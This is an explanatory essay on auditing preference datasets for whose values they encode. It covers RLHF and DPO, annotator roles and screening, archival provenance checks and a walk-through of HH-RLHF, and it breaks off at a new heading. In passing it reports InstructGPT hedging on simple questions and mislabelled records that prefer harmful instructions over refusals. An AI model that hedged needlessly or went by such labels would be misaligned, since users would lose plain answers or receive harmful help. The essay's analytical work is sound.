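# Auditing a preference dataset for whose values it encodes

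## What a preference dataset is, and the claim that a fixed one can be audited

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, candidate answers, and labels that record which answer to each prompt someone judged better. Developers use these datasets late in a language model's training, when it can already write fluent text, to teach it which answers people prefer. A person who compares the answers and labels them is called an annotator, and an AI system that does this is called an AI judge.

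Some comparisons in a preference dataset are about quality, as when one answer gets a date right and the other does not. Others involve values, as when one answer to a question about abortion gives substantive information and the other declines to discuss the subject. A model trained on many such choices picks up a tendency, and people outside the company that trained it may reasonably ask whose values that tendency reflects. A preference dataset seems to make that question answerable, since anyone with access to the file can read the choices. How fully it can be answered depends on what the file contains and how training uses it.

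### One record

The record below adapts an example from Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, with an illustrative label.

| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Is a hot dog a sandwich? |
| Answer A | Yes, meat in a split roll is a sandwich. |
| Answer B | That depends on individual beliefs. |
| Label | B |

The two answers differ in stance as well as content, even though the subject is trivial. A commits to a view and B leaves the matter to the reader, so a label preferring B also slightly favours hedging. The annotator may not have intended this, and may have chosen B just because it was shorter.

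Published records are often richer than this. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which three to five annotators graded each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified their grades in a sentence or two. The researchers then averaged the three grades that agreed most and rounded the result to a whole number, which became the overall label. Training usually discards even the strength of the preference. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Anthropic's early annotators used an eight-point scale, which the company then reduced to a binary signal.

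### How the records train a model

The older way to train a model on preference records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes its usual three phases. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. Next, they use that model to generate pairs of answers, collect labels on the pairs, and train a second model, the reward model, to score answers in a way that fits the labels. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

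The link between scores and labels is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into a scale:

Pr(B preferred to A) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and exp is the exponential function. Suppose the reward model gives the hedging answer B a score of 2 and the committed answer A a score of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the formula gives B a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The loss for one record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose B and 1.31 if the annotator chose A, so the correction is larger if the annotator chose A.

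Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 per cent. A score therefore ranks an answer against its rivals but doesn't measure whether the answer is any good. As Lambert points out, both answers in a pair can be wrong. The formula also has no term for the annotator, so a 73 per cent preference for B fits equally well if everybody wavers and leans towards B, or if 73 people in a hundred always choose B and the other 27 always choose A.

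Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, dispenses with the separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but derives an answer's score from the language model itself:

score = β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under a frozen reference copy)

The developer chooses the constant β. Suppose it is 0.1, and training has so far raised the log-probability of B by 4 and lowered that of A by 6. The scores are then 0.4 for B and −0.6 for A. The gap is again 1, so B again has a 73 per cent probability of being preferred.

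When DPO runs on a stored dataset, an auditor can read every answer the model learns from. In the final phase of RLHF, the model learns from new answers that are not in the dataset. No annotator compared these answers, and a reward model scores them by extrapolating from the annotators' labels.

### Fixed and growing datasets

A fixed offline dataset is one that developers collect before training and do not add to while the model trains. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, use "offline" for algorithms that rely on such a dataset alone. Online methods collect additional preference data adaptively, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes them. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that the distinction depends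 on whether the preference signal was stored beforehand or arrives in real time, not on whether the algorithm is DPO or RLHF. DPO, for example, can train on labels that an evaluator produced moments earlier.

Commercial practice tends to fall between the two. According to Lambert, developers highly value labels on answers from their current family of models, and a typical contract has a vendor deliver labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. Meta's Llama 2 went through 14 stages of data collection. *Lecture 6*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, treats many rounds of feedback and optimisation as normal for modern models. Each batch is a fixed dataset once it arrives, but an auditor who wanted to explain the finished model would need every batch, in order, and a record of which version of the model wrote the answers.

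### Why a fixed dataset looks auditable

Researchers who favour offline methods often do so for practical reasons. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, recommend DPO because it is stable and needs little computation. The claim that a fixed dataset can also be audited is best treated as an inference from the dataset's properties.

A fixed preference dataset gives every auditor the same evidence. Two teams who disagree about it can check the record on which they differ, which they could not do if the feedback came from live interactions that nobody recorded. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a platform that logged all the prompts, answers and labels from its expert annotators, and a plan to archive the final release under a persistent identifier so that later readers can retrieve the same version. A dataset can also be audited before a model is trained on it. A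 developer who learns of a bad record at that stage can delete or relabel it, which is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

Anyone can also repeat the analysis. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports an audit of the training portion of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. The audit used a statistical score to select the 8,500 most anomalous records, 5.3 per cent of the total, and a language model to compare each with the neighbouring record that contradicted it most. The model confirmed a contradiction in 41 per cent of these pairs, and the audit counted 3,873 flawed records in all. In some of them, annotators had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal. The model identified the flagged record as the faulty one in 32.4 per cent of cases, compared with 14.9 per cent for records drawn at random, so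 the score does help find flaws. The high rate among random records means that either flaws are common throughout the dataset or the model reports too many. Because the dataset is public, another team can check the disputed records to find out which.

Being able to reproduce a label doesn't show that it is right. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) describes a labelling system in which a language model first assigns attributes to each prompt and answer, such as whether the prompt asks for actionable steps and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight hand-written rules turn the attributes into a verdict on each answer, and a fixed ranking of verdicts produces the label. Anyone who has the stored attributes can recompute every label without calling the language model again. But if a label is wrong because the model misclassified the prompt,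 recomputing it gives the same wrong label. With human labels, an auditor can recount how many people chose each answer but can't reproduce their reasoning, because at most a sentence or two of it is recorded.

### The objection from volume

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (December 2022) raised the more basic doubt that even publishing the human labels used in RLHF would not shed much light on the aims of training. They noted that RLHF typically uses at least tens of thousands of these labels, which often remain private, and argued that "no one can feasibly understand or summarize the collective impact of so much information". They instead dropped human labels for harmlessness and had an AI judge apply a list of roughly ten principles in ordinary language, short enough to read in one sitting.

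They are plainly right about volume. At one comparison a minute, a person working forty hours a week would need about 67 weeks to read the 161,000 training comparisons in HH-RLHF. The reader would finish with an impression of the dataset but would not have measured what training on all of it does.

Constitutional AI still has this problem, though, because its AI judge generates a preference dataset, which Bai and colleagues mixed with human labels for helpfulness before training the reward model. A reader can learn from the principles what the judge was supposed to prefer, but can only check whether it did by examining the labels.

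The objection also applies only to reading a dataset, not to counting or sampling its contents. Nobody could summarise a national census by reading the returns, but counting them can still settle whether one town has more pensioners than another. Tools like the one Movva and colleagues built now summarise a dataset's preferences automatically. Bai and colleagues do show, however, that publishing a dataset is not enough to make its values plain to whoever opens it.

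### What an audit tests, and where values enter

An audit tests a stated claim against evidence that others can inspect. The claim "this dataset reflects human values" is too vague to test. But two auditors who agreed on how to recognise a neutral answer could separately check the claim that annotators, more often than not, chose a neutral answer over one that took a definite position.

It helps to know which part of the process a claim concerns. Movva and colleagues write the probability of a record as a product of three factors:

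Pr(prompt) × Pr(answers | prompt) × Pr(label | answers, prompt)

The vertical bar means "given". Someone supplies a prompt, one or more models usually produce the answers, and an annotator usually picks between them. Values can enter through each factor, as HelpSteer3-Preference illustrates.

Wang and colleagues took the dataset's prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations, so the prompts reflect what those users chose to ask about. They also filtered out potentially unsafe material, including profanity and stereotypes. The filtering is defensible, but it leaves the dataset with little evidence about when annotators think a model should refuse.

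The answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024 and whose terms permitted commercial use. The choice of models limits which preferences the labels can show, whoever the annotators are. In an example from Movva and colleagues, if both answers in every pair express secular values, or both express traditional ones, the dataset cannot measure a preference between secular and traditional values.

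The label depends on the annotators and their instructions. Wang and colleagues asked annotators judging computer code to consider whether it had enough explanatory comments. If the labels favour well-commented code, that preference comes partly from NVIDIA's guidelines. The third factor, like the Bradley–Terry formula, leaves out who the annotator was. Any such influence on a label that is missing from the dataset is hidden context, and only further documentation can restore it.

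Filtering before release can further change what a dataset shows about its annotators' values. Wang and colleagues removed pairs on which even the three closest grades differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that annotators had missed something important. Annotators may have disagreed on some of those pairs because their values differed.

### How much preference data is public in 2026

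An audit of this kind requires access to the dataset file. The table lists some of the best-known public datasets of human preferences, with sizes from Gao and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026).

| Dataset | What people judged | Size |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Pairs of answers to questions | 20,000 |
| Summarize from Feedback | Pairs of summaries | 92,900 training, 86,100 validation |
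| HH-RLHF | Pairs of chatbot replies | 161,000 training, 8,550 test |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Human-written answers in online forums | 385,000 |
| OpenAssistant | Quality of messages in 35 languages | 461,292 ratings |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Pairs of chatbot replies, graded | 40,476 |

Together these contain more than a million judgements, although that total combines ratings and comparisons, which are different units. Other datasets include Community Alignment, which *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced for research on diverse preferences. Much of the data is old. Wang and colleagues already considered the models behind HH-RLHF weak by the standards of May 2025.

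Most of the preference data that leading companies use is not public, and vendors' contracts often prohibit publication by default. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The HelpSteer series is the largest recent release of human preferences. Outsiders do not know what share of the labels behind the latest models came from people rather than AI judges, but Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to annotate data.

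Broader surveys also find limited disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier. This average is only a rough guide to disclosure of preference data, because the index covers far more. But its indicators include sources of new human-generated data and the instructions given to data workers, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Open models are only a partial exception. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

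California and the European Union require summaries of what training datasets contain, but Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that these rules leave the practices and reasoning behind the data undisclosed. Labelling instructions, for example, normally stay inside the laboratory, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*. OpenAI released the full instructions for its InstructGPT model in 2022 and later deleted them. OpenAI does publish a Model Spec, a statement of how its models should behave, but outsiders cannot check whether the labels, or the models trained on them, follow it.

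## Deciding what "whose values" means before the audit starts

An auditor with a preference dataset still needs a claim to test, and research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, rarely supplies one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values. Of these, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91 per cent named no particular group whose values a system should follow. These percentages are approximate, because two researchers coded each paper and agreed only about 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. The sample also stops in 2024. A recount would probably still find that most of the papers don't define values.

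Engineers can arguably build a helpful assistant without a theory of value, and most developers claim no more than that. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents on six model families from five companies. All five companies aimed at some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but only Anthropic and Alibaba described the result as alignment with human values. So an auditor should start with what the developer said, and press for a definition where the developer claimed to represent people.

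### The parties behind a label

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) are unusually frank about whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. They name their annotators, themselves and, through the prompts, OpenAI's customers. Other datasets also reflect the preferences of AI judges and the developers of other companies' models.

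| Party | What the party decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Which answer to choose | About 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT, and usually only one of them labelled a given comparison |
| Company that wrote the instructions | What counts as a better answer | OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room |
| People who wrote the prompts | Which subjects come up | OpenAI's customers, most of them admitted from a waitlist that began with its own employees |
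| Developers of the models that wrote the answers | Which options the annotator has | HelpSteer3-Preference used answers from 17 models |
| AI judge, if there is one | How to apply a written principle | In Constitutional AI, a model applied principles that Anthropic's researchers had chosen |

These parties' interests can conflict. As Ouyang and colleagues point out, a customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) notes that when an AI does the judging, designers choose the principles, but the AI's understanding of a word like "harmful" comes from the huge body of text it was trained on.

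When the parties agree, an auditor can't tell from the label alone which of them was responsible for it. If the instructions reward caution and the annotator is already cautious, the label would have been the same without the instructions. To separate the effects of the instructions and the annotator's own values, the auditor needs further evidence, such as labels on the same pairs from similar annotators given different instructions.

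### What the annotators are for

Who a dataset should represent depends on why the developer hired annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extension, evidence and authority. Suppose a user asks for the lyrics of a popular song, and an annotator must choose between an answer that prints a slur and one that blanks it out.

In the extension role, the annotator stands in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case, and picks the answer the designers would pick. The designers can overrule a label they dislike, because it was only an attempt to reproduce their view.

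In the evidence role, the annotator tells the designers something they don't already know, so designers who discard the label lose information. That information may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or what a community thinks, such as whether most people would find the printed slur offensive.

In the authority role, the annotators decide the matter. Their labels count because they are a representative group of the public, not because they are especially likely to be right. Coyne compares them to a small legislature and adds that the company probably has to consent to their authority.

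| Role | Whose values the dataset should contain | How to choose annotators | Is agreement among them a sign of quality? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' | For their ability to reproduce the designers' judgments | Yes, and so is agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Nobody's in particular, since the aim is accuracy | For expertise | Yes, because accurate judgments converge |
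| Evidence about a community's views | The community's | As a representative sample, or for their knowledge of what the community thinks | No, because the community may be divided |
| Authority | Those of the public the annotators represent | At random, so that they are representative | No, because representatives may legitimately differ |

The last column is important because developers routinely use agreement to measure the quality of their labels. In an OpenAI experiment on summaries, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, reported that annotators agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time. They had given the annotators detailed instructions and regular feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents this as an improvement on an earlier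 project, in which annotators had matched researchers on only 38 or 46 per cent of comparisons, depending on the task. (The earlier comparisons had four options, so lower figures were to be expected.)

Agreement of 77 per cent is a good result if the annotators were meant to extend the researchers' own judgments. If they were meant to show what the public likes in a summary, it is worrying, because they may have learned to answer like OpenAI researchers. Low agreement wouldn't be reassuring either, since it can come from carelessness or the lack of a settled preference as well as from real differences in values.

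A developer can't combine the roles freely. Coyne argues that extension and authority are incompatible, because a company that selects annotators for agreeing with it destroys the independence that would give them authority. Extension and evidence also conflict, unless the designers want to follow the facts or the community's views. Evidence and authority can be combined. A jury's verdict, for example, carries weight both because jurors are reasonably good at finding the truth and because the court chose them at random.

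A sceptic might say that annotators never have authority, since the company sets the questions, pays the wages and decides how to combine the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them alone. The reply is sound, but it makes the annotators' authority depend on what the company does afterwards, and they are only advisers if the company reserves the right to drop labels it dislikes.

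Coyne recommends choosing the role by topic: extension for the assistant's tone, evidence for medical facts and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. Some of these assignments are debatable. For example, Coyne would let representatives decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election, while accepting that the question has a factual answer. Many people would deny that this is a matter for a vote. Choosing a role is itself a value judgment, so an auditor should state which role a claim assumes.

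### How instructions carry a company's values

A company can easily change what a label means by changing its instructions to annotators, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It told annotators to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious annotator might have chosen a very useful answer with an error over a less useful but accurate one during training, then done the opposite during evaluation. Neither choice would show how that annotator personally ranks usefulness and truth.

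Instructions can affect the trained model too. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers. They suspected this was partly because they had told annotators to reward a readiness to admit uncertainty. They didn't test this explanation, and they called for more research on how different instructions change the data. Even so, an auditor who found a preference for hedging in such a dataset would be wrong to attribute it to the annotators without reading the guidelines.

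Anthropic gave less direction for HH-RLHF. According to Chalkidis, it mostly let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and it didn't screen them for agreement. Coyne therefore classes the project as evidence. Giving less direction leaves more room for the annotators' own values, but paid workers may still try to work out what the company wants.

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) saw this happen during several weeks of fieldwork at annotation companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia, reported in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. Staff there generally defined quality as doing what the client expects, and the client had the final say on disputed labels. In one project, a potential client asked a team to classify vehicles at a petrol station and let them choose the categories. The team tried to guess which categories the client would value most. Few annotators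 felt anyone was imposing a view on them, since most found the labels self-evident. Asking annotators whether the client influenced them may therefore miss much of the influence.

Pay gives workers a strong reason to comply with the client's instructions. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) analysed 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, mainly with workers at three platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. Some instructions warned that workers would lose their pay and their access to the task if they gave "low quality" or inaccurate responses, and accuracy meant agreement with the client. The platforms paid workers only once they had earned a minimum of 5 to 12 dollars, so anyone banned before then lost the money.

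One Latin American worker described labelling hate speech for a client who would not have counted a demand to kick out Latinos as hateful. The worker considered it hateful, but the client would have marked that answer wrong. Someone who later saw only the labels and the annotators' nationality might conclude that Latin Americans found the demand acceptable.

Most of the tasks in these two studies involved classifying images or moderating content, not comparing chatbot answers. The studies show how a client's view can replace an annotator's, but an auditor can't use them to estimate how often this happens in preference data.

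### What screening does to the pool

Companies also influence labels by choosing who supplies them. To select annotators for InstructGPT, OpenAI compared how candidates and its researchers flagged sensitive content and ranked model outputs, using 75 per cent agreement as a flexible cutoff. For Llama 2, Meta required candidates to agree with its criteria on 80 per cent of the answers in a test that included sensitive topics (Touvron and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). In another test, candidates had to match the team's preferences on more than 26 of 31 questions. Meta says it used these tests to select people for its various data collection tasks, though Chalkidis doubts whether they applied to everyone who labelled preferences.

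A made-up example shows why such tests move a dataset towards the developer's values. Suppose two equal-sized groups of candidates take a 40-question test with a pass mark of 32. Thirty questions concern plain quality, and every candidate has a 90 per cent chance of matching the developer's answer to each. On the other ten, the developer prefers the more cautious answer. The first group shares this preference and still has a 90 per cent chance of matching on each question, but the second group has only a 30 per cent chance. If the questions are independent, about 98 per cent of the first group will pass but only about 25 per cent of the second, so people who favour caution will outnumber the others by about four to one among those hired. The two groups are equally competent, and competence may have been all the developer wanted to test.

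A company still has good reasons to screen candidates, because some can't read the language well or click at random, and their labels would represent nobody's values. Meta's first test, on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, mostly measures skill. The shift towards the developer's values comes from questions that competent people answer differently because their values differ. A developer who wants evidence of public opinion could leave those questions out of the test, and one who keeps them could publish the test and the number of people who failed it.

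Companies can also narrow the pool of annotators for particular subjects. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, reports a pilot round on 100 examples with predetermined labels. The project then reserved all prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial topics for annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had extra training in ethics and safety. This may well protect other workers from disturbing material, but it also means the smallest and most closely managed group labelled the prompts where values were most likely to matter.

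Outsiders know less about current practice at the largest companies. Chalkidis found that most of the detail comes from papers published in 2022 and 2023, and that documents on later models contain very little about how companies choose and train annotators. An auditor shouldn't assume that OpenAI or Meta still uses the same cutoffs.

Screening annotators for agreement is consistent with a company's claim that they extend its designers' judgment. Describing the same annotators as independent is misleading, and Coyne calls this misattribution. The annotators or the public then seem responsible for the model's behaviour, although the company has kept most of the control.

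### Writing a claim that could fail

A representation claim names a population and a quality, and is precise enough that some result would refute it. Suppose a company says its dataset reflects human values. The dataset includes 2,000 pairs of answers to questions about abortion. In each pair, one answer stays neutral and the other takes a side, and the labels favour the neutral answer in 70 per cent of pairs. The company's statement could mean at least three things about neutrality on abortion.

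| Population and role | Representation claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's policy staff (extension) | When choosing between neutral and committed answers, the labels match a staff member's choices as often as another staff member's choices do | Staff judge 300 of the pairs without seeing the labels. They match one another 90 per cent of the time, but the labels match them only 70 per cent of the time |
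| Adults living in Ireland (evidence about a community's views) | The labels favour neutral answers as often as adults in Ireland would, to within ten percentage points | A random sample of 1,000 adults judges the same pairs and favours the neutral answer only 45 per cent of the time |
| Adults living in Ireland (authority) | The labels record the choices between neutral and committed answers of a panel drawn at random from adults in Ireland, and the company left them unaltered | Recruitment records show that the company removed panel members who disagreed with its own answers |

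The same labels could pass the first test and fail the second. The dataset would then reflect the views of the policy staff but not those of Irish adults. The second and third claims concern the same people but need different evidence. A survey that contradicted the panel wouldn't by itself refute the third claim, just as an opinion poll doesn't overturn a jury's verdict. But a large gap between the two would be a good reason to check how the company selected the panel.

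The auditor should write down the claims, including the margin of ten points, before looking at the labels. Otherwise the auditor can too easily pick whichever population or quality happens to fit. An auditor who tests a hundred qualities at the usual 5 per cent significance level should also expect about five false alarms by chance, even if the dataset matches the population on every one.

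## Tracing where the records came from

A representation claim is about particular people's choices, so an auditor has to establish that the file contains those choices before interpreting them. If a developer had added an AI judge's labels to the Irish panel's without disclosing it, a close match with Irish opinion would prove nothing about the panel. The auditor therefore needs the dataset's provenance, a documented history of where its records came from and what anyone has done to them since. Archivists have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, and several of their practices also apply to preference datasets.

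### How archivists keep track of records

Archivists keep the records of one creator together and separate from everyone else's, a principle they call *respect des fonds*. A fonds is everything that a single office, company or family accumulated. According to the Society of American Archivists' entry on *respect des fonds*, Natalis de Wailly set out the principle in a French archives circular in 1841 as an alternative to sorting documents by subject. Archivists follow it because a document's origin affects what it means. A letter complaining about a bridge is evidence that a complaint arrived if it comes from the files of the office that built the bridge, but if it comes from the writer's own papers, it may never have been sent.

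Archivists also preserve original order, the arrangement the creator gave the records. Holmes (1964), writing about practice at the US National Archives, warns that regrouping loose papers makes it hard to reconstruct the sequence of events, hides how efficiently an agency worked, and makes the agency's own registers and indexes useless. Archivists may draw up any other arrangement on paper, as long as they don't move the originals.

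The chain of custody is the list of everyone who has held the records. Holmes tells archivists to study the agencies that inherited a set of files as well as the one that created it, because any of them may have discarded or reorganised some of the records. After settling the arrangement, archivists write finding aids, the inventories and indexes that show what a collection contains and where to look.

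Somebody must also decide what to keep, which archivists call appraisal. Jo and Gebru (2020), in *Lessons from Archives*, describe how the Hoover Archives in Stanford do this. A mission statement defines the subjects of interest, and a collection policy specifies what to look for and where. Archivists then judge whether a set of papers is rare, authentic and valuable enough to take. Finally, they go through the papers folder by folder and may still discard items that are irrelevant or too private. Archives document these decisions along with the collection's contents, so a later reader can find out why something is missing.

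Jo and Gebru proposed that machine learning adopt much of this. They wanted dataset builders to publish mission statements, record what they added and removed, and have several people review each decision. They also suggested hiring full-time data staff bound by a code of conduct, and forming consortia to share the cost. Their test case was WebText, the eight million documents that OpenAI collected for its GPT-2 model by following links from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. They noted that OpenAI hadn't explained whether or how it selected Reddit's forums, or when it collected the links. They conceded that the archival approach is expensive for very large datasets, and that careful selection gives a lot of power to whoever does it.

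### Labels made to order

The comparison with archives doesn't hold for how the records are created. Archives usually receive records that somebody made for another purpose, such as minutes that a clerk took for a council rather than for historians. Preference labels exist only because a developer ordered them. As *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out, paid annotators usually produce them inside managed production systems, where working conditions may affect what they notice, tolerate or reward.

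An auditor could have a complete record of how each label was handled after the annotator clicked and still lack what did most to shape it. The record therefore also has to cover how the labels were commissioned: the instructions, the screen the annotators saw, their pay, and the rules for hiring and dismissing them. Archives, by contrast, didn't commission most of what they store, although some do commission oral histories.

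The New York Public Library's guide *Original Order* notes that the order, ownership and origin of digital materials can be more ambiguous than those of paper. Anyone can copy a preference dataset, shuffle it and post it under a new name in a few minutes, and the copy may show no sign of this.

With those limits in mind, an auditor can turn each archival practice into a check.

| Archival practice | Check on a preference dataset | Problem it can reveal |
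|---|---|---|
| Chain of custody | Match the file's hash and version to those the developer published | Someone changed the file after its release |
| Respect des fonds | Trace each row to a source dataset, a batch and the models that wrote the answers | Labels from several groups look like the work of one |
| Original order | Look for dates, conversation identifiers and original row numbers | The instructions changed partway through |
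| Documented appraisal | List every filter and deletion, with row counts before and after | The developer dropped close calls or unwelcome labels |
| Finding aids | Compare the documented files, fields and counts with the actual ones | Someone merged, reversed or rewrote labels |

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single letter changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are, for practical purposes, identical. A matching hash shows that the auditor has the file the developer released, but not that the labels in it are genuine, because a file of invented labels would also have a hash.

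Harmless changes, such as shuffling the rows, also alter a file's hash. The auditor can therefore also hash each row separately, using the prompt and the two answers but not the label. Putting the answers in alphabetical order first keeps the hash the same if they are swapped. Suppose an older version of a dataset has 10,000 rows and a newer one has 9,400. If every row hash in the newer version also appears in the older one, but 150 of those rows now have the other answer marked as preferred, the developer needs to explain 600 deletions and 150 changed labels.

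### Working through HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF is a good dataset to practise on because Anthropic described its collection at length in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). That paper came out eight months before the Constitutional AI paper, which was by much the same team.

Crowdworkers in the United States typed messages to a chatbot, which offered two replies each time. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from there, typically producing about four comparisons in all. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for help with anything that could be done in text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply.

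The data came in three batches.

| Batch | What wrote the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early assistant, before any training on preferences | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of assistant, with a preference model selecting from several drafts, most often 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | None |

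The batches aren't independent. Anthropic trained the preference model used for the second batch on the labels from the first, so the first batch's annotators influenced which replies the second batch's annotators saw. If both batches favour polite refusals, that is weaker evidence of a widespread preference for them than if the batches had been collected independently. An auditor should look for the batch in folder and file names, since merging the files into one table can lose it.

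The next step is to compare the table's counts with the released data. The counts total 162,000, close to the public dataset's 161,000 training comparisons, so they probably leave out the test data. But *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024), an independent audit of the dataset's contents, reports 42,000 conversations in the harmless portion, while the table gives 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. Perhaps Anthropic never released the 2,000 from the second batch. Counting the rows in each released file should settle this, and it's much better to do that before calculating percentages.

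#### Labels that changed after the click

In the Constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues wrote that a crowdworker had labelled the reply "deemed more helpful or harmless". In red-teaming, however, the workers picked the more harmful reply. Both accounts can be true if somebody reversed the red-teaming labels after collection, making the reply the worker passed over the preferred one. This is legitimate when there are only two replies. But an auditor who doesn't know about the reversal could misread thousands of labels, and any record that wasn't reversed would train a model to prefer the more harmful reply.

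The conversations themselves can be used to check the reversal. The worker's next message followed the reply they had picked, so in a red-teaming conversation the reply marked as rejected should normally appear in the later turns. If the preferred reply appears there instead, the reversal may have failed. The check works only if the file contains the later comparisons, and it can't be applied to the last comparison in a conversation, which has no later turns. It could still help explain some of the records that *First-Order In-Context Shapley* flagged because the label favoured a harmful instruction over a refusal. Some of those may be processing errors, and others may be a worker's mistake or real opinion.

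Other labels don't record a worker's choice. During the online phase, Anthropic let workers hired through the freelancing site Upwork edit one of the two model replies. It then assumed the edit was better than the original and stored that comparison instead of the worker's comparison of the two model replies. This affected less than 10 per cent of the online data, or at most about 2,200 records, in which a human partly wrote the preferred reply. An auditor can look for candidates by searching the online batch for pairs with nearly identical wording.

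#### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic dropped every comparison where the worker chose the weakest preference before it reduced the workers' graded preferences to a binary signal. The detailed instructions told workers to choose a button near the middle if two replies were equally good or bad, so the filter mostly removed comparisons where the worker saw little difference.

This is reasonable for training, but it can make workers' opinions look more decided than they were. Suppose workers compare a neutral answer with a committed one in 1,000 pairs, and the filter removes 400 pairs on which they barely had a preference. If 420 of the remaining 600 labels favour neutrality, the dataset shows 70 per cent support for it, although workers clearly preferred the neutral answer in only 42 per cent of the pairs they judged. An auditor would need to know how many comparisons the filter removed to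 tell how far this happened in HH-RLHF.

Anthropic also banned a few workers for very poor work. An auditor would want to know whether their earlier labels stayed in the dataset. For comparison, *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which describes a preference dataset about how AI agents handle personal information, states that its developers removed low-quality annotators and everything they had labelled.

#### Instructions that changed along the way

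Anthropic's guidance was loose, and it changed partway through the project, when the company sent its regular workers a message with more advanced suggestions. One was to ask the chatbot for important information and treat factual inaccuracy as harmful. Another was to try nonsense questions, such as why it's important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, to see whether the chatbot would object.

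A red-teaming label from before the message probably concerns something offensive or dangerous, while a later one may just mark the reply with the worse mistake. The message also included topic suggestions, so it influenced some of the prompts as well as the labels.

A public record consists of two transcripts, one marked chosen and the other rejected. It has no date, so an auditor can't separate the labels given before the message from those given after it. It also omits the strength of the preference, the model behind each reply and any identifier for the annotator. Anthropic may still have this information and, if so, could publish more of it. But it collected the workers' demographics in an anonymous survey, so it probably can't connect them to individual labels. An audit report is more useful if it distinguishes information a developer hasn't released from information it never recorded,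 because only the first kind of gap can still be filled.

### Datasets labelled by AI, and mixtures

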